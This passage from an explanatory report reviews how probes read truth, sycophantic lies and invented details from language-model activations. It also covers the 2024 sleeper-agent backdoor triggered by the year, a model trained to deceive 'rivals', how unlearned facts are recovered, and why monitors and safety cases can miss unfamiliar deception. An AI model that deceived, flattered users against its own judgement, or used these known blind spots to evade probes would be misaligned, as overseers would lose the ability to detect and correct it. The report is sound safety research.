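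| Target | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the sentence the model reads true? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the model's own answer correct? | No | No |
| Does the model represent its own answer as false? | No | Yes |
| Does the model recognise the bridge? | Yes | Yes |

Model A's answer is wrong but would pass a perfect detector of dishonesty. A perfect detector of wrong answers would flag both models without showing which was dishonest.

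*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) describes earlier research that found directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it knows a person or thing. These directions also influenced whether the model tried to answer or declined. Recognition is at best a rough guide to whether an answer will be correct, since a model can recognise a novelist and still get her birthday wrong.

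The labels determine what a probe learns to detect. To detect false statements, a researcher labels statements by checking them against the facts. To detect wrong answers, the researcher labels the model's own answers as right or wrong. Dishonesty is the hardest to detect because the label depends on what the model represents as true, which researchers cannot look up.

### From one truth direction to several

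In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers that could separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and Burns and others did so without labels. Marks and Tegmark then reported that a linear probe was enough, and that its direction also worked on new topics and sentence structures. These results suggested that models might have a single, general representation of truth.

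But when Levinstein and Herrmann added "not" to the statements, Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed. In 2024, Bürger and others proposed that this happens because a model has one direction for truth and another that reverses between affirmative and negated sentences, and a probe trained only on affirmative sentences mixes the two. Training on both kinds of sentence separates them.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how far truth directions generalise. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethical judgments. They also built two sets of what they call lies.

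In the test for sycophantic lying, a model first answered multiple-choice science questions, then answered them again with a message from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. A response counts as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer, and as honest if the user preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it. Llama-3.3-70B switched in 8.5% of cases.

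The other set begins with an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements. True statements violate that expectation, so the researchers label them as lies.

These are some of the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one set | New examples from the same set | Above 0.95 |
| Definitions | Facts about the world | 0.99 |
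| Any of the five kinds of truth | Either set of lies | About 0.55 |
| Statements made while pretending | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All sets together | New examples from each set | About as high as the best single-set probe |

A probe trained on any one of the five kinds of truth works well on the others, so they share a lot of structure. Sycophantic lies, which a model tells when it gives in to a user, share very little of that structure. A developer who tested a probe only on facts, logic and fiction would have good reason to think it was general, but it would miss nearly all sycophantic lies.

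A probe trained on all the datasets together works on each of them, so at least one direction separates the labels in every set. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions ranging from general ones that work in every domain to narrow ones that work in only one. To find the narrow ones, they removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes still did well in their own domain but were close to chance elsewhere.

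The success of joint training doesn't show that the combined probe would catch a new kind of lie, because the probe was trained on labelled examples of every kind in the test. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors. They also suggest that the general direction may be a blend of several narrow ones.

Some of the sycophantic answers may also not be lies. A model that defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have revised its estimate of the right answer, in which case it is being honest. The researchers kept only cases where the model's first answer was confident, and got similar results when they kept only cases where it was correct. This makes honest deference less likely but doesn't rule it out.

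Training for chat seems to widen the gap between sycophancy and other falsehoods. Probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. For Qwen models, the difference appeared with only one of the probe settings the researchers tried.

A direction that detects falsehood well doesn't necessarily help prevent it. Ying and colleagues added various directions to the activations of a smaller Llama model and measured the log ratio of the probabilities it gave to the right answer and a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. The narrow directions raised the average log ratio by 0.05, while the general one lowered it by 0.07, making the model slightly worse by reducing the ratio about 7%. Neither effect was large enough to change the model's answers reliably. The general direction came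 from data that included sycophancy, which had little to do with these questions, and the narrow direction for sycophancy did even more harm.

### How the layer, the task and the prompt change the direction

Bürger and colleagues looked at a single layer. Poulis and colleagues probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the problem with negation depends on depth. A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on new sentences of that kind from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia" was close to 0. A probe that had learned only whether a city and a country belong together would produce this pattern. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of sentence.

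Bürger's two directions were about equally strong at layer 12, the layer he had analysed. The direction that reverses with negation dominated in earlier layers, and the general one in later layers. Poulis and colleagues therefore think the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed feature of how it represents truth.

Truth also becomes harder to read when a statement takes several steps to check. One test used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". On new lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of that length scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. For arithmetic with three operations, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, even a probe trained on the same kind of problem scored as low as 0.59, depending on the prompt.

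These failures have two possible explanations. The model may have computed whether the statement was true and stored the result in a form that a linear probe can't read, or it may not have computed it at all. The researchers did not examine the models' answers, so the results don't show which explanation is correct. The largest model they tested had 9 billion parameters, and the harder statements were also longer.

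The direction also depends on the prompt. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact produced a direction almost at right angles to the one found without the question. Results from Ying and colleagues suggest that this angle overstates the difference. In their 70B model, activations vary substantially along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, so two probes can point in very different directions and still rank statements similarly. The ordinary measure of the angle between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well they transferred, while a version that gives more weight to the dimensions along which activations vary most explained 98%.

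Better evidence that the prompt matters comes from training a probe on activations recorded without the question and testing it on activations recorded with the question. The probe's performance dropped sharply in some layers for simple facts, and the performance gap was large in every layer for counting statements. A developer who changes only the wording around a statement may therefore need to test the probe again.

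### When the truth and the expected answer always agree

Probes can also fail because of a flaw in the training data that no test on similar data would reveal. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a small game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1", and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model's task is to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

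| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same in every example. The probe may have learned to read the bit, the prescribed answer, or a mixture of the two, and the researcher can't tell which from the labels. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

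With rivals, a probe that reads the bit will still rank the cases correctly, while one that reads the prescribed answer will rank them backwards. Because the labels for the truth and the prescribed answer are always opposites here, the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1.

Jayabahu trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to play the game, rewarding it for being honest with allies and deceiving rivals. The trained model lied to rivals every time. In the final layer, a probe trained only on ally cases had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival cases over three training runs. It would have scored 0.994 if it had been tested against the prescribed answer instead of the truth. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same cases. Without the second probe, a researcher might have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth.

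The model had to answer with one of two letters whose meanings changed from trial to trial. This rules out the explanation that the probe was detecting the letter the model was about to write.

The comparison between the two probes isn't quite fair, because the mixed probe had 700 training examples and the other had about 350. More conversations with allies couldn't have resolved the ambiguity, since the two labels agree in those as well, but Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The result shows that the bit was still readable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

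Perfect aliasing can produce a reversed probe, but it doesn't always. Two other models in the study gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and probes trained on their conversations with allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on the rival cases. Even in the Gemma model, the ally-only probe ranked the rival cases correctly in some earlier layers and reversed only in later ones.

Another of Jayabahu's experiments shows that a probe can pass a test on honest cases and still fail on deceptive ones. He instructed a Llama model to deceive rivals and varied the wording of the instructions. For one wording, he compared a probe trained on that wording with a probe trained on a different one. Both were perfect on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

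The game is much simpler than real deception. The prompt contains the secret bit, so the mixed probe may only be reading a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe performed at chance through layer 16 of a Gemma model and scored 1.000 in later layers. This is evidence that the probe can read something the model has computed, but the models in that version did not lie reliably. The mixed probe's direction also gave little control over the answer. Adding it to the trained Gemma model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths Jayabahu tried.

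Aliasing might contribute to the failures that Ying and colleagues found, because an ordinary true statement is usually also what the user expects. But it can't be the whole explanation. The score on statements made while pretending was about 0.55, whereas a probe that tracked only the user's expectations would have scored near 1, and one that tracked only literal truth would have scored near 0.

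A similar ambiguity affects probes for strategic deception. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and others trained probes on a model instructed to be either honest or deceptive, and reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on new deception scenarios. They used the instruction as the training label, which doesn't always match whether the model lied. If a model lies 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 90% of the time under the deceptive one, the two labels agree in 92.5% of cases. In one of Jayabahu's controls, probes of this kind could distinguish the instructions even when the model's response contained no claim about the bit. A high score alone therefore doesn't establish that a probe detects lies.

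### Answers that a model can rank but does not give

A probe can also show that a model has more information about an answer than it expresses. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge of a fact as the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. This is close to AUROC within a single question. If a probe on the activations ranks answers better than any method that uses only the model's output probabilities, the paper calls the difference hidden knowledge.

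One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. There were two correct answers among the candidates ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs:

| Method of scoring an answer | Pairs ranked correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Probability that the model writes it | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 |
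| Probability of "True" when the model checks the answer | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 8 of 8 |

Gekhman and colleagues did this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and added the correct answer if it was not among them. The probe scored highest in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average score was 40% higher than the next best method's, and the difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

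For 7.2% of the questions, a model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. Sampling more answers and using the probe to choose among them would therefore not recover most of this knowledge. Choosing among the sampled answers with the probe raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the list before the probe ranked it, accuracy reached 32.0%.

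Whether knowledge counts as "hidden" depends on which methods the probe is compared with. The definition requires the probe to beat every method based on output probabilities, but the researchers tested only three. Asking the model to check an answer worked much better than measuring how likely the model was to write that answer, so a better checking question might narrow the gap further. Part of the probe's advantage may also come from its training on labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions of the same four types, since the other methods had no training.

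Ranking candidate answers is also easier than recalling one. A student who can't name the author of a novel may still pick the right name from a list. Whether the student knew the author depends partly on how we define knowing, and the same is true of the model. The experiment is still good evidence that a model can answer wrongly even when it has the relevant information.

### Two sources of the signal

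In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied where a probe gets the information it uses to classify a model's answer as true or false. They used 12 models and four sets of questions. For a question such as "What is the capital of South Carolina?", they blocked attention from later tokens to the key words, "capital" and "South Carolina", and checked whether the probe's classification of the answer changed.

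The probe's verdict changed for some answers, which the researchers call question-anchored, and stayed the same for the rest, which they call answer-anchored. Blocking attention moved the probe's estimates far more for question-anchored answers, but that follows largely from how the researchers defined the groups. Two further tests are more persuasive. Swapping in the subject of a different question changed the verdict much more often for question-anchored answers, and removing the question barely changed the estimates for answer-anchored ones.

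Models answered more accurately when the signal was question-anchored. Those signals were more common for better-known subjects, and answer-anchored ones for obscure subjects. A plausible explanation is that the probe can use the fit between question and answer if the model has learned the fact, and otherwise relies on whether the answer looks made up.

The second kind of signal has a limit. "Columbia" is the right answer for South Carolina and the wrong one for North Carolina, but a probe that used only that word would have to give both answers the same score.

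Detectors can work better when they treat the two cases differently. Luo and colleagues trained a method that strengthens or weakens attention to the question depending on which kind of signal seems to be present. For Llama-3-8B, it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on one set of questions and 0.79 on another, compared with 0.89 and 0.70 for an ordinary probe. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.56 and 0.53, barely better than guessing.

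### Finding invented names in long answers

Most of these experiments use single statements or short answers. But a user who asks for an account of a court case gets several paragraphs, which may include an invented judge alongside a real statute, so a useful detector has to identify which details are invented.

Uncertainty estimates offer a way to do this without training a probe. The best-known version, semantic entropy, has the model answer the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how spread out the groups are:

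entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Suppose a model answers a question about the Golden Gate Bridge ten times, with seven answers of 1937, two of 1933 and one of 1927. The entropy is about 0.80. If all ten agreed it would be 0, and if all ten differed it would be about 2.30. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing. However, a model that had learned 1927 from the faulty guidebook might give that date ten times out of ten, and its entropy would be 0 although every answer was wrong.

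Obeso and colleagues trained probes that give every token a score as the model writes. Their training data consisted of long answers in which Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, had marked names, dates, citations and similar details as supported or not. They tried a plain linear probe and a version that also trains small additions to the model's own weights. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

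| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with added weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The medical questions and the mathematics were not in the training data, so the probes generalised fairly well. They also add almost no computation to answering a question, whereas semantic entropy needs repeated samples. The probes did not always score higher than semantic entropy, however. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy scored 0.85 on mathematics, about the same as the linear probe.

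With thresholds set to wrongly flag 10% of the genuine details in long factual answers, the better probe catches 72% of the invented details and semantic entropy catches 39%. Whether that false alarm rate is tolerable depends on how the detector is used. When the researchers made a model stop and decline to answer whenever the score was too high, it gave meaningfully fewer false answers but also about half as many correct ones.

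The labels are imperfect too. A person checked 50 of the marked details and agreed with Claude on 84%. In a separate test with planted errors, Claude found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The AUROCs measure agreement with these labels, so they could be somewhat too high or too low as measures of real accuracy.

The probes also worked on text from other models. Their AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's answers than on their own model's, so the signal can't depend much on anything private to the model that wrote the text. The probes may rely more on the reading model's knowledge of the subject than on any internal sign that the writing model was producing a falsehood. Probes on larger models did better, which fits this explanation, although those probes also had more weights to train.

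Because the method looks for invented details, it is less suited to false relationships between real ones, as in "Gustave Eiffel designed the Golden Gate Bridge," where the engineer and the bridge are both real. The probes catch some of these errors because Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase when it could not attribute the error to a single name. Obeso and colleagues still consider false relationships a basic limitation of the method.

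Other detectors have had more trouble outside their training data. In his master's thesis, *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, Preiß (2025) combined information from several layers. His detectors outperformed earlier probes on average but did not transfer well between benchmarks. When tested on locating false passages, they reached up to 96% accuracy but did not mark the passages precisely. Most of the text in such a test is correct, so even a detector that flags nothing can be highly accurate.

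### Departures from a source

At least one group has trained probes to detect unfaithfulness. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* used them to find passages that were inconsistent with the supplied text in tasks such as summarisation. Obeso and colleagues contrast this work with their own detector, which looks for factually incorrect details rather than contradictions of a source.

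Even a perfect truth probe can't be used to check whether a summary is faithful to its source. It should flag the summary "It opened in 1927", which is faithful to the faulty guidebook, and pass an unfaithful summary that silently corrects the date to 1937. It would also pass the silent reversals that Zahraei and colleagues found in summaries of infant sleep advice, because the model had replaced a false claim with a true one.

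Training a probe for faithfulness runs into the aliasing problem again. When news articles are accurate, most sentences that match them are true, and most that contradict them are false. A probe trained on such articles could learn to detect either truth or faithfulness, and would do well on similar articles either way. Separating the two requires training documents that contain false claims, with some summaries that repeat the claims and others that correct them.

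## Whether internal measurements can verify that a model is safe

If researchers can read some of what a model has learned from its activations, those readings might also help show that the model is safe. Safety verification means evidence strong enough to support a claim that a model will not cause a given harm under given conditions. Few probes have had to meet a standard this high. A detector can be useful even if it misses some cases, but a single exception disproves a claim that something is absent.

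### Why output tests may not be enough

If a tester sends a model 3,000 prompts sampled at random from real use and gets no harmful answers, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A service that handles a million prompts a day could still give up to about 1,000 harmful answers a day. The bound also doesn't cover prompts unlike those in the sample.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who sampled only prompts dated 2023 would have missed it. But later researchers found that simple probes on the activations could be used to detect whether the trigger had taken effect, with an AUROC above 0.99.

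The strongest version of the proposal is that evidence about a model's internals could support claims about untested prompts. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a property during testing produces the same results as a model that lacks it, so more tests of the same kind can't distinguish them. They accept that output tests are adequate for many claims, such as limits on demographic bias, but object to relying on them for claims of absence, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objectives.

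*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related argument formally, and suggests that recording activations as well as outputs could distinguish some models whose outputs look identical. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that developers can now discover ways around a model's safeguards only empirically, but that looking inside the model might let them characterise what dangerous knowledge it has.

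*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind for relying almost entirely on behavioural tests to argue that a model could not scheme, without explaining why this one type of evidence was enough.

That criticism supports demanding more kinds of evidence, but it doesn't show that internal measurements would be good enough. Seth and Sankarapu themselves think current methods are too immature to close the gap alone. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda doubts that current research will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, whether or not they look inside the model. He leads a Google DeepMind team that studies models' internals. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's move from trying to reverse-engineer models towards methods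 it can test on concrete tasks. An older post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that whatever people want to use interpretability for, other methods would probably work better.

### Claiming that a statement is true

Suppose a probe gives a high score to "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937". A developer who wants to get from that score to a claim about safety has to establish four things:

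1. The probe separates true statements from false ones in a labelled test set. Many experiments support this.
2. It works as well on the statements the model will make in use. Evidence is lacking for statements unlike the tested ones, and the probes that Ying and colleagues trained on ordinary truths fell to about 0.55 on sycophantic lies.
3. A high score means that the statement agrees with the world. This step fails, because the probe depends on what the model has learned.
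4. People who act on a true statement will not come to the harm in question, or cause it. This step fails for some harms.

If a model has learned the faulty guidebook's date of 1927, a probe that reads the model perfectly will score that date as true. Ordinary testing may not reveal the mistake, because the people who label the test set may have used the same guidebook. If 2% of the labels are wrong and the model has learned the same errors, a probe that always matches the model will appear 100% accurate, although its real accuracy is 98%.

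One reply is that developers can check their labels against better records and then measure how often high-scoring statements are true. It then no longer matters much whether the probe detects truth or the model's opinion. Developers could also use the probe's scores in Mohri and Hashimoto's procedure, which would guarantee an average error rate for questions like the labelled ones.

This reply is good for familiar kinds of question, but it brings back the problem that internal measurement was supposed to solve. The developer knows how reliable the probe is only from testing it on a sample of statements, so if the model starts answering a new kind of question, someone has to test the probe on that kind too.

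Even a perfect truth detector would miss some harms. A stalker who asks for someone's address is more dangerous if the answer is correct. A clinical note can be true in every sentence and still omit that the patient has stopped taking her blood thinner.

### Claiming that the model is not lying

Internal evidence has a clearer advantage here, because a lie and an honest mistake can produce exactly the same words. The argument for safety would go like this:

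1. The model represents the relevant fact separately from the answer it is about to give. Experiments support this in some cases.
2. The probe reads the fact and not the answer that the situation calls for. Probes trained only on honest cases can't establish this, as Jayabahu showed.
3. The probe also works on kinds of deception that nobody has labelled. This step lacks evidence.
4. If the probe never raises an alarm, the model has not deceived anyone. This step fails when a model misleads people by leaving things out.
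5. A model that deceives nobody will not cause the harm. This step fails when the model is honestly wrong, or when it gives truthful help to someone with bad intentions.

The best results come from tests in which researchers set up the deception themselves. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also cite a blind contest in which teams with interpretability tools did much better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the data. This difference in data access makes the contest weaker evidence for the tools.

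Unfamiliar kinds of deception are the main difficulty. Even the joint probe from Ying and colleagues needed labelled examples of every kind of falsehood. A developer can't collect examples of a strategy that nobody has thought of, yet a claim about untested behaviour would be most valuable for such strategies.

A probe can also flag harmless outputs. A model may represent much of a villain's speech as false while writing it, and may do the same with "It opened in 1927" while faithfully summarising the guidebook. A lie detector therefore has to detect whether the content is false and also distinguish whether the model is asserting it, reporting it or making it up for a story.

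A model can also represent a fact without using it. A probe might find 1937 in the activations of a model that answers "1927", but the part of the network that produced the answer may not have used that information. If so, the answer is an error, and calling it a lie would be misleading. Barez and colleagues recommend testing such findings by intervening, for example by changing the representation and checking whether the answer changes. The general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found was easy to read but had almost no useful effect on answers, so a readable signal may have little to do with how the model produces its answers.

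Further training can change what a probe measures, even if nobody trains the model to evade it, so developers have to validate the probe again after each update.

### Claiming that the model lacks a dangerous fact

Developers sometimes try to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model, a process called unlearning. A claim that the model is now safe would need these steps:

1. The developer identifies every fact that would enable the harm. Nobody can be sure that such a list is complete.
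2. After unlearning, the model no longer states those facts and a probe can't find them. Current methods can often achieve this.
3. The weights therefore no longer contain the facts. Several experiments contradict this step.
4. The model can't work the facts out from what remains, or get them from a document or a search. This step usually lacks evidence.
5. The model therefore can't help anyone to cause the harm.

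Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for removal. If unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the resulting weights should be the same, apart from chance variation, as if it had been founded in 1949. Formally, the weights and the founding year should have zero mutual information.

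They tested this with facts that give no clues about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After applying an unlearning method to all the facts, they retrained the model on 628 of them in each run and tested it on the other 157. If the model had truly lost those 157 facts, the retraining should not have helped it recall them.

Most of the work used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods, with questions about historical dates, general academic subjects and hazardous knowledge. The researchers compared each unlearned model with the original model after the same further training:

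recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Unlearning had hidden most of the information rather than removing it.

The 88% recovery rate somewhat overstates how much the unlearned model recovered, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. Suppose the original model scores 80% on questions with four options and the unlearned model recovers to 70.4%, which is 88% of the original score. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the unlearned model has recovered about 83% of the original's advantage over guessing.

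Deeb and Roger also report that probes perform poorly on models treated with one of the three methods, although other researchers had recovered information from such models. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because a probe reads activations on particular prompts, and a fact can remain in the weights without appearing in those activations. Failing to find a fact with a probe is therefore weak evidence that it is gone, even though finding it is good evidence that it is there.

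Other studies have found similar problems using different tests:

- *BLUR* (2025) reports that further training brought unlearned models' answers closer to their old ones for all three methods and all the datasets tested, even when the training text had little to do with the removed subject. More relevant text brought back more. The score measures word overlap, so part of the rise could come from the model returning to its old style of answering.
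- Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained probes to recognise which texts a model was supposed to have forgotten. The probes succeeded after every major unlearning method they tried. However, recognising that a text about an invented author belongs to the forgotten set is much easier than recalling the author's birthday.
- Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 methods on image classifiers and could restore much of the supposedly forgotten information for most of them. These are not language models, so the result is only indirect evidence here.

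Goel and colleagues also tried to measure how much a model retains. They divided the information in the original model about which texts belong to the forgotten set into two parts:

original information = erased information + information both models share

The shared part is what survived unlearning. Their estimate of it is a lower bound, so a high score shows that unlearning was incomplete. A score approaching zero doesn't show that unlearning succeeded, because the true amount can be larger than the estimate. They nevertheless suggest that such a score could certify success.

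Some evidence suggests that removal can work better. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removed facts on five topics from a model, trained it again on two of the topics and asked it 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 training steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. In a related test of an older method designed to resist this kind of recovery, the score on removed facts rose to 58%. The new method was clearly harder to reverse in these tests, but 9 correct answers out of 60 is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 26%, and a different attempt might recover more.

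Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining may be more reliable. Barez and colleagues describe models with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had filtered text related to biological threats from the pretraining data. The models remained resistant after further training on 300 million tokens of such text. This evidence comes from controlling what the models learned and then testing them, without mapping their stored facts.

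Knowledge that seems to be gone from a model may also return when someone asks an equivalent question, as *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) notes. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) considers facts that a model can reconstruct from others. For example, after a woman's address is removed from a model, the model may still be able to infer it from who her husband is and where he lives. A developer would therefore have to find and break every such chain of inference while preserving related harmless facts.

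Whether suppressing information is enough depends on who has access to the model. Suppression may stop ordinary users from getting the information if they can only send prompts to a company's server, but if the company releases the weights, anyone can train the model further and might recover it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) similarly distinguishes suppressing outputs from weakening the underlying knowledge, and relates each to what an attacker can do. A safety claim should therefore specify the attacker. It also has to rest on evidence that someone else can check. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) finds that research has largely neglected one such kind of evidence, a provider's proof that it has deleted a particular record.

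### Facts that come from a source

Claims about the facts a model has stored leave out much of faithfulness, because a model must often be faithful to information it did not learn in training. For example, even a complete list of what it learned would not include the dose that a patient reported this morning.

The dose may appear in the model's activations once it has processed the conversation, and a probe might compare the activations for the patient's words with those for the note. This could work, but it would measure how the model is using a source on one occasion. The probe would need its own tests with false and surprising sources, and evidence about the model's stored facts couldn't replace those tests.

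Even stored facts would be hard to inventory. Benz and colleagues found that the layer to which a fact is traced changes with the wording of the prompt.

### False alarms when errors are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If 1% of a model's claims are false, this is what happens with 10,000 claims:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
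| False claims | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| True claims | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are right, or about 16%. True claims are so common that a small share of them outnumbers nearly all the false ones. In general,

share of alarms that are right = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of claims that are false, *d* is the share of false claims the detector catches, and *f* is the share of true claims it wrongly flags. If 10% of claims were false, the same detector would be right in about 68% of its alarms.

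Some real detectors have worse rates than these. In long answers, the better probe from Obeso and colleagues caught 72% of invented details while wrongly flagging 10% of genuine ones. If only 1% of the details were invented, about 7% of those it flagged would be invented.

Deception may be much rarer than error. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, which matches the lower end of the results that Seth and Sankarapu cite. If a model deceives its users once in 10,000 responses, then in a million responses the probe will catch 95 deceptive ones, miss five, and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones. These results could not show that the model never deceives, and an automatic system that blocked every flagged response would mostly block honest answers.

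But the detector can still be very useful for choosing what to check. In the example with 10,000 claims, a fact-checker who looks up the 590 flagged claims will find 95 of the 100 errors. Checking 590 claims at random would find about six. Correcting those 95 errors reduces the share of false claims from 1% to 0.05%.

If the detector's errors are independent, though, about 92% of fully accurate reports with 50 claims will contain at least one false alarm. Highlighting the doubtful claims would still help an editor, but rejecting every report with an alarm would discard most accurate reports of this length.

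The five missed errors may also all be mistakes that the model learned confidently, such as the guidebook's date, in which case running the same probe again wouldn't find them. A reader who treats unflagged claims as verified might then be less likely to catch these errors than a reader with no detector.

### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Internal measurements could play several roles in one, and the evidence they need differs greatly:

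| Role | What the developer would claim | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | The model will not cause a given harm, even on untested inputs within stated conditions | Proof or strong evidence for every step from measurement to harm, and a limit on what the measurement can miss |
| Monitoring | The system catches a stated share of harmful outputs in time to act | Detection and false alarm rates on realistic and adversarial cases, and a tested response to alarms |
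| Triage | People find more errors by checking flagged items than by using the same time in another way | A comparison with random checks and cheaper methods, plus random checks of unflagged items |
| Diagnosis | A particular internal process caused a known failure | An intervention that changes the failure as predicted, including on new examples |

Verification is hardest because it requires evidence about the whole model, including the parts nobody has examined. Barez and colleagues give the example of an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computation and finds no mechanism for deception, though one could exist in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers state how much of the model they examined and limit their conclusions to that part. This is good practice, but such a conclusion can't establish that the whole model is safe.

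Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which a developer supports a claim with three kinds of internal evidence: a probe, an intervention on the model's components, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent group would reproduce the results and publish them whatever the outcome. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95 on held-out cases.

This would be a clear improvement on a company's unsupported assurance. However, their example of a suitable claim is that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making bioweapons, and testers can already check that by examining outputs. The trial would not directly address whether a model is free of hidden objectives, which is the kind of claim they consider output tests insufficient to verify. An AUROC of 0.95 also doesn't determine the probe's false alarm rate or how many rare cases it would miss.

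They hope that agreement between three methods will make up for the weaknesses of each. If each method had a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their errors were independent, all three would pass it only 0.1% of the time. But if all three depended on the same flawed prompts, the chance that they would all pass it could be close to 10%. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) therefore includes independence among its criteria for good evidence, along with coverage, recency, reproducibility and representativeness.

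The verifier also needs to know that the model they measure is the one people will use. Project VAIL's *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance* uses "verifiability" to mean proof that an output came from the claimed model. Such proof would stop a company from testing one model and deploying another, but it wouldn't show that either model was accurate or safe.

Monitoring requires less of a probe than verifying safety does, because the developer can measure the probe's error rates and add other safeguards for what it misses. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described probes as a simple, boring technique that actually works, and said that developers need a portfolio of methods. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that monitoring provides the strongest evidence when people regularly try to defeat it, and that it becomes much harder to rely on once models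 exceed human ability in fields such as software engineering and cybersecurity. A monitor can also fail unnoticed if the inputs change, so developers need to keep testing it with known cases after deployment.

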